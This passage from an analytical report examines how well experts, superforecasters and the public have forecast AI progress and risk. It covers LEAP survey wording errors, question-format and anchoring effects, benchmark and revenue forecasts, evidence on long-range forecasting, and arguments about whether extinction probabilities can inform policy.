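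Gus's best answer also depends on the scoring rule. If the institute instead penalized the absolute error, he should answer 0%, because he thinks there is a 77% chance that nobody will choose "rapid". In the question, panelists were told only that the scoring would reward truthful answers, and were directed to a list of methods the institute might use.

For unlikely scenarios, the predicted share will often be higher than the probability. For example, an expert might see a 10% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of panelists to recognize it, and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose "rapid" by mistake. Her best prediction of the share choosing "rapid" is 0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 15% = 22.5%, which is more than twice the probability she gives to rapid progress, mostly because of the panelists she expects to choose it by mistake.

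The 23% is also an average, whereas most of LEAP's headline figures are medians. Murphy and colleagues used averages here because the shares for the three scenarios have to add up to 100%, and medians don't always do so. If three experts each put 100% on a different scenario, the median for every scenario is 0%.

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where the institute had posted *Introducing LEAP*, found the error within days. One of them noticed that the institute had left out the words "best matching". The omission matters because panelists had only three scenarios to choose from, so a world with almost no progress would still count as "slow". The same reader then questioned whether the figures were probabilities at all, and a blogger who writes as titotal took up the question with the institute. By early December the institute had corrected the report and the post,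 which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow".

The correction fixed the description but could not change the answers already given. At least one participant later said he had read the question as asking for a probability, and nobody knows how many others did. The institute had already dropped a question about AI in schools because so many people misunderstood it. The finding about company leaders does not depend on this one question, though. The median expert also expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, while Amodei had warned that overall unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within five years.

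The readers could catch the mistake because Murphy and colleagues had published the whole question, including more than two pages of scenarios. The appendix contains other errors. Panelists forecasting employment saw a table with the wrong total for blue-collar jobs, 4,530,000 instead of about 4,178,000, although the growth rate below it was right. Those forecasting AI use at work saw a baseline of 2% of hours, from an early version of a study that now gives a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues' report uses the midpoint, 4.1%. Readers who wonder whether the low baseline held the forecasts down can at least see that panelists were shown it.

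A correction does not reach every secondary source. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger, used the corrected wording in December, but Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* describes the experts as "putting 23% odds on rapid AI progress".

The Forecasting Research Institute did later ask for a probability about artificial general intelligence (AGI), but it was still the probability of a vote. In Wave 8, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. The institute headed this result "Most experts expect 'AGI' before 2100", so a reader has to read past the heading to learn what the panel forecast.

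When forecasters' reasons are published, outsiders can also check how others interpret the forecasts. In a short post on Wave 5 in February 2026, the institute called superforecasters the most bullish group about AI's forecasting ability, because they expected AI to beat the institute's forecasting benchmark by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Good Judgment read the written reasons and found that many of the same superforecasters thought an early win would mean little, because the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024 and the institute tests AI systems so often that one might pass by luck. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, so it has an interest in this reading, but anyone can check it against the published reasons.

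### When the format changes the answer

Alongside the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed members of the public about the chance of human extinction by 2100. When it asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave the odds of some other events, such as a lightning strike, as examples, the median answer was 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold difference.

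One likely cause is anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward a number they have just seen, even if it has little to do with the question. Examples like the lightning strike would pull answers down. Asking for a percentage may push them up, because people tend to think in whole numbers and the smallest one above zero is 1%.

The form of the number may matter even without examples. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive a 5% chance as less likely than a 1 in 20 chance. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely might therefore be comfortable writing 1%, but find "1 in 100" alarming and choose a much larger X in "1 in X". The finding is about numbers people read, so it is only suggestive about the numbers they choose. The same paper recommends frequencies for chances below 1%, where percentages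 need decimals, and advises giving a figure in more than one format. A survey could do this by showing "0.3%, or 3 in 1,000" as the forecaster types.

The institute changed the format and the examples at the same time, so the public survey cannot show how much each contributed to the drop. Separating the two effects would require at least four versions, using percentages or odds, each with and without examples.

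Critics suspect that anchoring affected the tournament's experts as well. The background material on AI risk included seven earlier estimates: 5% four times, 1 in 10, "0 to 10%", and 0.05%. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%, close to the most common figure on the list. A participant who put the risk above 20% suspected instead that others had treated 10% as the extreme view and had not wanted to exceed it.

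The results do not show whether the list influenced the forecasts. Superforecasters had the same list and gave 0.38%, so it did not determine anyone's answer, but both groups might have given different figures without it. Testing this would require a comparison group, such as a random half of the participants who forecast before seeing the list.

The effect may well be smaller on tournament participants than on the public, because many of the experts had thought about extinction long before the tournament and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. But the public's shift was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter. If odds and examples had lowered the experts' 3% estimate by a factor of 7,500, a hundredth of the factor in the public survey, it would have become 1 in 250,000. The tournament did not ask its participants the odds version, so the size of the effect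 on them is unknown. The institute has since said that LEAP will include tests of how questions are framed.

Wording also affects forecasts of dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, asked about milestones in two ways. One version asked for the year by which a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, and the other asked for the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. The two versions should agree, because someone who gives an event a 50% chance within 25 years should also give a date 25 years away for a 50% chance. The results differed on every prediction question, and the survey team averaged them. Averaging is reasonable when neither version is clearly better, but a reader who sees only the average can't tell how much the answer depended on the wording.

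### The case for keeping client work private

Some clients have good reasons for secrecy. If an agency published a question about how likely an AI-assisted attack on a particular control system is, it would reveal which system worries it. Companies may insist on confidentiality before sharing plans that could make the forecast more accurate. Experts may also be franker in private, as the laboratory staff who spoke to Gladstone's team probably were.

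Outsiders can't find the mistakes in an estimate that is shared privately. If the institute had sold its 23% to a ministry in a private briefing, the officials would have had to notice the mistake themselves, and they might have received only the summary.

Secrecy also lets clients choose which results to release. Suppose a client commissions four independent forecasts, each as likely to be too high as too low, and publishes only the highest. The published figure has a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of being too high, even if every forecaster worked honestly and competently. A reader who doesn't know about the other three forecasts can't correct for this.

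Partial or delayed publication is a compromise, and the Forecasting Research Institute seems to be moving toward it. Josh Rosenberg, its chief executive, wrote in the discussion thread *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty* that it had finished private research on AI and cybersecurity and would soon publish some of it. That would help outsiders check the method, though they would still have to trust the institute's choice of what to release. The client could provide a stronger safeguard by announcing, when it commissions the work, who is doing it, how they will choose the panel, and whether it will publish the results, all without revealing the sensitive question.

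### What economic forecasters already do

A survey can publish each expert's answers without naming the expert. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, part of the American central bank, does this with its Survey of Professional Forecasters, which covers the economy. The bank's *Individual Forecasts* page has a file of the answers going back to the last quarter of 1968. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each panelist has a confidential ID number that stays the same for every variable they forecast, and the bank does not publish names or employers with it. The bank also tracks the survey's accuracy.

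AI risk surveys follow some of these practices. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, scores them, and withholds their names, but its reports give percentiles, whereas the Philadelphia Fed releases each person's answers. The 2022 tournament was more open, and outsiders have reanalyzed its individual forecasts. Its outside reviews include *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024), written for The Unjournal, which publishes assessments of research papers, and the review for the *International Journal of Forecasting*, where Karger and colleagues presented the first results. Reviewers can examine the design and the statistics, but they can't check whether a forecast for 2100 is right.

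Even if ID numbers replaced names, readers might recognize a few LEAP panelists from an extreme answer and a field of work, because those panelists have stated their views on AI catastrophe so often. The institute could reduce this risk by leaving out the field or grouping the most extreme answers together. An outsider could then use the remaining data to test whether the experts who give the highest chances of catastrophe are more or less accurate than their colleagues on questions that have already resolved, which is not possible with percentiles alone.

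## How accurate have these forecasters been about AI so far?

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had resolved, and the institute compared participants' accuracy on them with their forecasts of risks up to 2100. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations were all close to zero. Participants who had forecast the near future well were about as worried about the long run as those who had forecast it badly.

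A government therefore can't use those scores to choose between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates of AI risk. The scores do show that both groups expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did.

### The 2022 tournament

The table shows the probability that each group gave to the actual outcome of four notable resolved questions. Three were about scores on benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

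| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An accurate forecaster who gives events a 2.3% chance should see about one in 43 of them happen, so one miss like that could be bad luck. Four misses in the same direction look more like a mistake, but they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be, because all four outcomes depended largely on how fast language models improved. Anyone who misjudged that was likely to be wrong on all four. The experts' forecasts gave the four outcomes together about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters' did, but that figure assumes the outcomes were independent.

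The superforecasters still tied with the experts over all 38 questions, partly because they were more accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields, superforecasters expected less of new technology than experts did, which made them less accurate on AI.

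Individual participants were also no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend, partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but the institute found no evidence that the median was more accurate than the trend formula. A government that pays for a panel could also ask for the trend formula's forecasts, which cost almost nothing to produce.

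### Earlier misses

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt offered prizes through Hypermind, a commercial forecasting platform, for forecasts of AI benchmark scores. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to be 12.7% by June 2022, and that many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. At the end of that month Google announced Minerva, a model that scored about 50%.

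Steinhardt ran another contest for 2023, and the forecasters again underestimated the results. His own forecasts were closer. The best MATH score, 69.6%, was slightly lower than he expected, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score, 86.4%, was slightly higher, at the 66th. Two results are too few to show that he is well calibrated, but neither was far from what he expected, and he had made these forecasts after seeing the first contest go wrong.

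Forecasters in 2022 had some reason to be cautious about predicting fast AI progress. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, mentioned in Open Philanthropy (2023), found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasts had overestimated the speed of progress. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, some participants in the tournament (XPT) cited Metaculus's optimism about AI as a reason to expect advanced AI later. These participants may have been correcting for a bias that had already reversed.

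Metaculus has also published an analysis of its AI forecasts, in response to a claim that they were little better than chance. Its Brier score on yes-or-no questions was 0.207 (lower is better). Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the forecasts had a modest advantage of about a sixth. Metaculus did better when the question asked for a quantity.

### One panelist's comparison

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours and a member of the LEAP panel, made the widest comparison of forecasters in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He compared predictions by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and himself with about 18 months of results. His own predictions came from an article he wrote in March 2025 and the formal forecasts he made for LEAP from August that year.

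Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. His own forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI had already scored 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but the best model had scored 53% a year before that. Three of his five formal forecasts were within the range he had given, and the other two were much too slow.

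The largest misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers, and their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

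The experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) a year before the solution were less far off, with a median forecast of a 60% chance by 2040. The solution doesn't prove that forecast wrong, but its early date counts somewhat against it. Spreading the 60% evenly over the 15 years or so would give the first year only about 4%, and most of the experts probably thought the early years less likely than the later ones.

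Todd says company leaders were more or less the only group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18. A predicted development could therefore take three times as long as forecast, which is a large error for a regulator planning around it. Leaders' remarks are also hard to score. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but without resolution criteria, nobody can say whether he meant code at Anthropic or everywhere.

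Some confident predictions failed. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false Aidan McLau's 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. It also marks as false a programmer's prediction that his own company would have AGI, by his definition, before the year ended. He had offered to bet up to $100,000 on it.

McLau's forecast shows how much a score depends on the deadline. His 60% earned a Brier score of 0.36, while a 7% forecast would have scored 0.005. But an AI solution arrived about nine months after the deadline. If the question had been whether AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027, McLau's 60% would have scored 0.16 and Todd's 7% would have scored 0.86. A panel's organizers can therefore make cautious or bold forecasters look better by choosing the year.

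Todd's comparison has other weaknesses. He reports his misses openly, but he is judging his own forecasts, and the result favours the argument he made in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the Millennium Prize problems all reflect the same surge in AI's reasoning ability, as the tournament's four surprises did, so they are not independent evidence. Eighteen months of unusually fast progress would also make anyone who always predicts fast progress look accurate.

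Scoring forecasts before their deadline also overstates how often forecasters underestimated AI progress. A forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was already too low when a model scored 53% in 2025, but a forecast that is too high can't be shown wrong until the deadline arrives. Todd, for example, expected the leading AI companies to have $225 billion in annualized revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) by the end of 2026, and he thinks that may prove too optimistic.

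### How far the panel has moved

Like Todd's, several of LEAP's forecasts appear to have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Before the survey closed, METR's record for the longest software task completed by AI rose from 1.5 hours to just over three, nearly reaching the panel's forecast for the end of 2026. Good Judgment recounts that the median forecasts published in February for when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasting benchmark, ranged from 2028 among superforecasters to 2033 among the public. By July, AI had probably drawn level, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The question of when AI will beat superforecasters remains open.

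Superforecasters expected faster progress than the other groups on that question, although Todd ranks them among the slowest overall. They also gave the panel's earliest median date for AI completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. These two questions suggest that by the spring of 2026 superforecasters were no longer the group most sceptical of fast AI progress.

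The experts' forecast of 2030 still implies a sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings, so reaching eight hours in mid-2030 would mean one doubling about every 20 months. METR found that the length of tasks AI completes about half the time doubled roughly every three months between March 2024 and February 2026. The two measures may grow at different speeds, but the difference between 20 months and three is large.

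Panelists answered the same question about AI's impact by 2040 in summer 2025 and spring 2026, which gives the clearest evidence of how much they have changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the share of experts who thought a "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". But the experts' average rose by only 0.2 on a ten-point scale. That is a small revision for a panel whose benchmark forecasts had been so inaccurate, though panelists could reasonably think that benchmark results are weak evidence of AI's effect on society.

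Josh Rosenberg of the institute said in 2026 that he was "underwhelmed" by how accurately typical experts and superforecasters had forecast AI's abilities. He said the institute was using LEAP to identify "Top AI forecasters" and hoped to share the results soon. Such a list would be useful, but if it were based on a single year of fast progress, it would tend to favor people who had expected fast progress, whether or not they had good reasons. It would be more useful once it also covered a period when progress was slower than expected.

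### Benchmarks, business and harm

Epoch AI's analysis of forecasts for 2025 is especially useful because it scores the same 421 people on several kinds of question. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
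| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These enthusiasts were close to right on research tasks and mathematics but overestimated progress on software bugs. Their 40% forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting score to 24% around the time of the survey. Some of those whose software forecasts were too high had argued that companies were working hard on that benchmark and that scores climb quickly once they start to rise. Many thought companies would avoid reporting high scores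 on hacking contests because such scores would attract scrutiny.

AI progress has mostly been slower than in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In February 2026, two of the scenario's creators estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of its pace. At that rate, something the scenario expected to take a year would take about 18 months. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%. They raised their own estimate to about 75% in July as more data came in, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%. So although most panels have underestimated AI progress, some forecasters have overestimated it.

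Even optimistic forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue. Part of the error in Epoch AI's survey came from an outdated starting figure, since the three companies' revenue was already about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Tripling that would have given $19.2 billion, still far below actual revenue. The superforecasters on LEAP expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

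Evidence on AI use at work is less clear. Todd says most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure turned out to be 5.7%. But LEAP's panelists had seen the outdated 2% baseline, and 5.7% falls within the range that replaced it, so they may have been misled about how much AI was already being used rather than how fast its use was growing. Most forecasters expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now, and Todd agrees they were right.

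Forecasts of harm are much harder to score. Epoch AI's forecasters gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for its models in 2025 for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasters' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, although three questions are far too few to judge them. The questions were also about OpenAI's decisions on its own products rather than injuries or losses.

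In biology, forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI. They expected it to match top virologists on a laboratory test after 2030, although it had already done so when they made the forecast. They also expected AI to help novices in Active Site's laboratory trial far more than it did. There is even less evidence about the accuracy of forecasts on regulation. The main example is the American reporting rule for large training runs, which participants in the Metaculus workshop had thought unlikely.

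No catastrophe of the size in LEAP's question has happened, which is consistent with every forecast of it so far. Even if none happens by the end of 2030, that will provide almost no evidence about which forecast was more accurate, because the LEAP panel gave that outcome a 99.7% chance and the Metaculus workshop gave it 98%.

### What the errors mean for risk estimates

Forecasters who greatly underestimate how fast AI's abilities will improve can still be right that the risk is low. An estimate of catastrophe depends on when dangerous AI arrives and what happens once it does, and almost all the scored forecasts are about timing. Among Epoch AI's forecasters, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well over the year as those who expected them later. The two groups differed in what they thought benchmarks meant, and a year of benchmark results can't settle that disagreement.

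The timing error affects any risk estimate that depends on the pace of progress. LEAP's estimate, for example, is a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050 if progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow. A panelist who gives both of these estimates and becomes more confident that progress will be rapid should raise their overall estimate, even if they haven't changed their mind about the risk at either pace.

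The 2022 superforecasters' answers give a rough idea of how much a mistake about timing could affect their risk estimate. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. They put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% overall, but at more than four times that, or at least 1.5%, if AGI arrived by 2070. Together, these figures imply a risk of about 0.2% if it did not. Raising the chance of AGI by 2070 to 80% while keeping both conditional estimates would put the overall risk at about 1.3%, more than triple the superforecasters' estimate but less than half of the AI experts' 3%. These calculations are approximate because the medians come from different people and won't fit together exactly.

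Forecasters may also overestimate how much AI helps an attacker, as they did with the novices in the laboratory. Correcting that mistake would lower their estimate of the risk and might cancel part of the correction for timing. Nobody has enough results on harm to say which correction is larger.

The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, though only five AI experts answered. If he does, the superforecasters will have been badly wrong about timing again, but that won't show whether their estimate of what AGI would do to people was accurate.

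## Can anyone forecast AI risk decades ahead?

The main risk estimates from the 2022 tournament cover the period to 2100, so hardly anyone who made them will live to see the result. The closest thing to a test is to check forecasts on other subjects that were made decades ago and whose deadlines have passed.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

While working on *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for probabilities of outcomes 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last deadline passed in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) published the scores in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

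The forecasters were a mix of specialists in the topic and highly educated generalists. One set of questions asked whether each of about 20 countries would openly declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test explosion. The other set, which Tetlock used only in 1997, covered 40 places where a border might move or a region secede. He chose things that change slowly because nobody could hope to name the American president 25 years ahead.

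The table compares the forecasters' average Brier scores (lower is better) with those of two simple rules. The first is to predict that nothing will change. The second is to always forecast the true frequency of change, which is hard to beat because nobody could have known that frequency at the time.

| Topic and horizon | "No change" | True frequency | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
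| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' score was half that of the true-frequency rule. On average, they gave the countries that went nuclear a 72% chance of doing so and the others 9%, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. In forecasts about borders, both groups beat the simple rules, but specialists did no better than generalists.

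In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) explain the difference with an idea from the political scientist Daniel Treisman. Expertise helps when events have regular causes, but not so regular that everyone can see them. To get nuclear weapons, a country needs certain materials, skills and motives, and a specialist can check for each. Borders change for many local reasons, and few people specialize in both Sri Lanka and Canada.

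Some parts of AI risk are easier to forecast than others. Who will be able to train the next generation of models depends on chips, money and staff, which specialists can count. Whether those models kill a tenth of humanity could depend on as many chance events as the outcome of a border dispute does, so specialist knowledge probably helps less there.

The good result on nuclear weapons rests on few events, since only three countries changed status in the period: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan's tests followed India's, so these three were not independent. The specialists also gave Iran a 52% chance of getting nuclear weapons within 25 years, but it had not done so by 2022.

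The study's bigger limitation for AI risk is that forecasters had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, and Tetlock told them to round down to zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. About 65% of answers were zero. Someone who thought an event had a 0.4% chance and someone who thought it had a 3% chance would both have answered zero. The study is evidence that some people can tell likely events from unlikely ones decades ahead, but it can't show whether anyone can accurately estimate small probabilities that far ahead.

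### What became of old technology forecasts

There are many more old forecasts about technology, but reviewers disagree widely about how accurate they were. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), US Army researchers Kott and Perconti report an average accuracy of 76% for 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They also cite a 2013 review by Fye and colleagues that found only 14% of technology forecasts successful at horizons of 11 years or more.

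Most of that gap probably comes from differences in scoring. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, and gave partial credit for near misses, while Fye's team required the event to happen close to the forecast date. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available", and some of their forecasts came from a military adventure novel. They did not count technologies that appeared without being predicted, which they call a profound limitation. This matters for governments because the most important AI danger may be one that nobody predicted.

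Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up from the company behind Fye's review. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts from official and think-tank reports, most of them published between the 1960s and 1990. The success rate was 34% for forecasts 10 years ahead, 33% for 11 to 20 years, and 36% for more than 20 years. The rule for success was more generous to distant forecasts, so the similar rates don't show that they were as accurate as near ones. A 10-year forecast could miss by three years and still count as a success, while a 30-year forecast could miss by nine.

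Forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for expert judgment. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, so the comparison is weak evidence about experts in general. Still, it fits with the 2022 tournament, where the median forecast did not clearly beat a formula that continued the current trend.

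Forecasts about information technology have done better than others. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports a panel's ratings of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted in 1967 for the end of the century. The panel judged fewer than half of the predictions good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communications. Kott and Perconti found a similar pattern, with 87% accuracy for sensing, computing and communications and 65% for weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright suggests that computers were easier to forecast because their cost was already falling steadily in 1967. This record is mildly encouraging for forecasts of what AI will be able to do, although recent ones have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. The record has little bearing on forecasts of how many people AI will harm.

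Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the Mullins review at Open Philanthropy, was disappointed by this evidence. Muehlhauser (2019) explains in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that the old forecasters rarely gave probabilities, which makes a 36% success rate hard to judge. It would be poor if they had been certain of their forecasts, but good if they had given each one a 25% chance. Many of the forecasts were also too vague to score. One from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that could pass an IQ test and do nothing else would count.

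### Why skill over a year may not last for decades

Superforecasters earned their title on short-range questions, where they could see the results within months and adjust. Someone who forecasts 25 years ahead gets that feedback only once or twice in a career.

Selecting forecasters for their accuracy on short-term questions is also a problem, because the skills needed to judge whether a president will survive until September may not be those needed to judge what a superintelligent machine would do. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy over the first few years did not predict forecasters' views on long-run risk. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes the questions that resolve in 2030 will show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views from the rest.

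Small errors also grow over time. Suppose the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every three months, but a forecaster thinks it doubles every six. The forecast will be too low by a factor of four after one year, which might still seem reasonable, and by a factor of about 1,000 after five years.

People also make mistakes when they extend a yearly risk over a long period. A 1% chance of nuclear war each year, if the years are independent, adds up to a 63% chance over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters raised their estimates for longer periods, but often by too little. LEAP's medians don't show this error. A 0.3% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 is about 0.07% a year, which would give roughly 1.6% by 2050 and 4.8% by 2100, close to the panel's 2% and 5%. This calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays constant, which may not be true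 when AI is changing so fast.

There is some evidence that short-range forecasting skill lasts over longer periods. Given a random country that went nuclear within five years and one that didn't, there was a 98% chance that specialists had given the first a higher probability. At 25 years the figure was still 97%. For generalists it fell from 93% to 89%, and on borders it fell for both groups from about 86% to 75%. Tetlock and colleagues extended these trends and estimated that border forecasts would be no better than answering 50% every time after a little more than 50 years, while nuclear specialists would still do much better than that after 100. These estimates come from curves through three points, so the exact numbers don't mean much.

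However, *Is Capability a Liability?*, a 2026 paper, describes an experiment in which 28 language models forecast quantities such as population and territory in a simulated world. The more capable models forecast better than the others at the shortest horizon and worse at the longest. The long-range result is not very precise, and people may not fail in the same way, but the experiment is a reason to be wary of choosing long-range forecasters by their short-range scores.

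### How little a quiet record proves

Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at roughly 0.4%, and AI experts put it at roughly 3%. Suppose two groups gave these same estimates for each of 100 independent disasters. The chance that none of the disasters happens would be 67% if the lower estimate were right (0.996¹⁰⁰) and about 5% if the higher one were (0.97¹⁰⁰). If none happened, that would favour the lower estimate by 14 to one.

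Humanity will go through the rest of this century only once, however. One group's forecast implies a 99.6% chance of survival, and the other's implies 97%. Someone who considered the two groups equally credible today, and found humanity still alive in 2101, should then think there was a 50.7% chance that the group with the lower risk estimate had been right. Checking every year wouldn't help, because surviving each of the 75 years is the same evidence as surviving the whole period.

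In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues asked nuclear specialists and generalists for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. Specialists said 11% on average and generalists 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had used one in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, and people would now be writing about how experts missed the danger. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether the true risk was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, there would be a 28% chance of 25 years without a nuclear attack.

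### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this makes estimates of the probability of extinction from AI useless for government. Their main example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) is the 2022 tournament. They argue that a government which limits people's freedom owes them a reason they could accept, and that a forecaster's estimate of 3% is not such a reason, though they don't object to people making these forecasts. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and think all three fail for this risk.

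One way to forecast a risk is to count past cases. A car insurer can look at thousands of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction from AI, people have suggested comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

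Another way to estimate a probability is to deduce it from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids, even though no human has seen a civilization-ending impact. They have observed thousands of small impacts, they know how frequency falls as size rises, and they can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory connects the size of an AI model to the chance of disaster.

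The remaining option is to trust the forecaster's judgment because of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor object with a thought experiment about two forecasters who know the true chance of every event. One reports it faithfully, while the other never goes below 1% and so greatly overstates the rarest dangers. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, and a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the faithful forecaster would score better.

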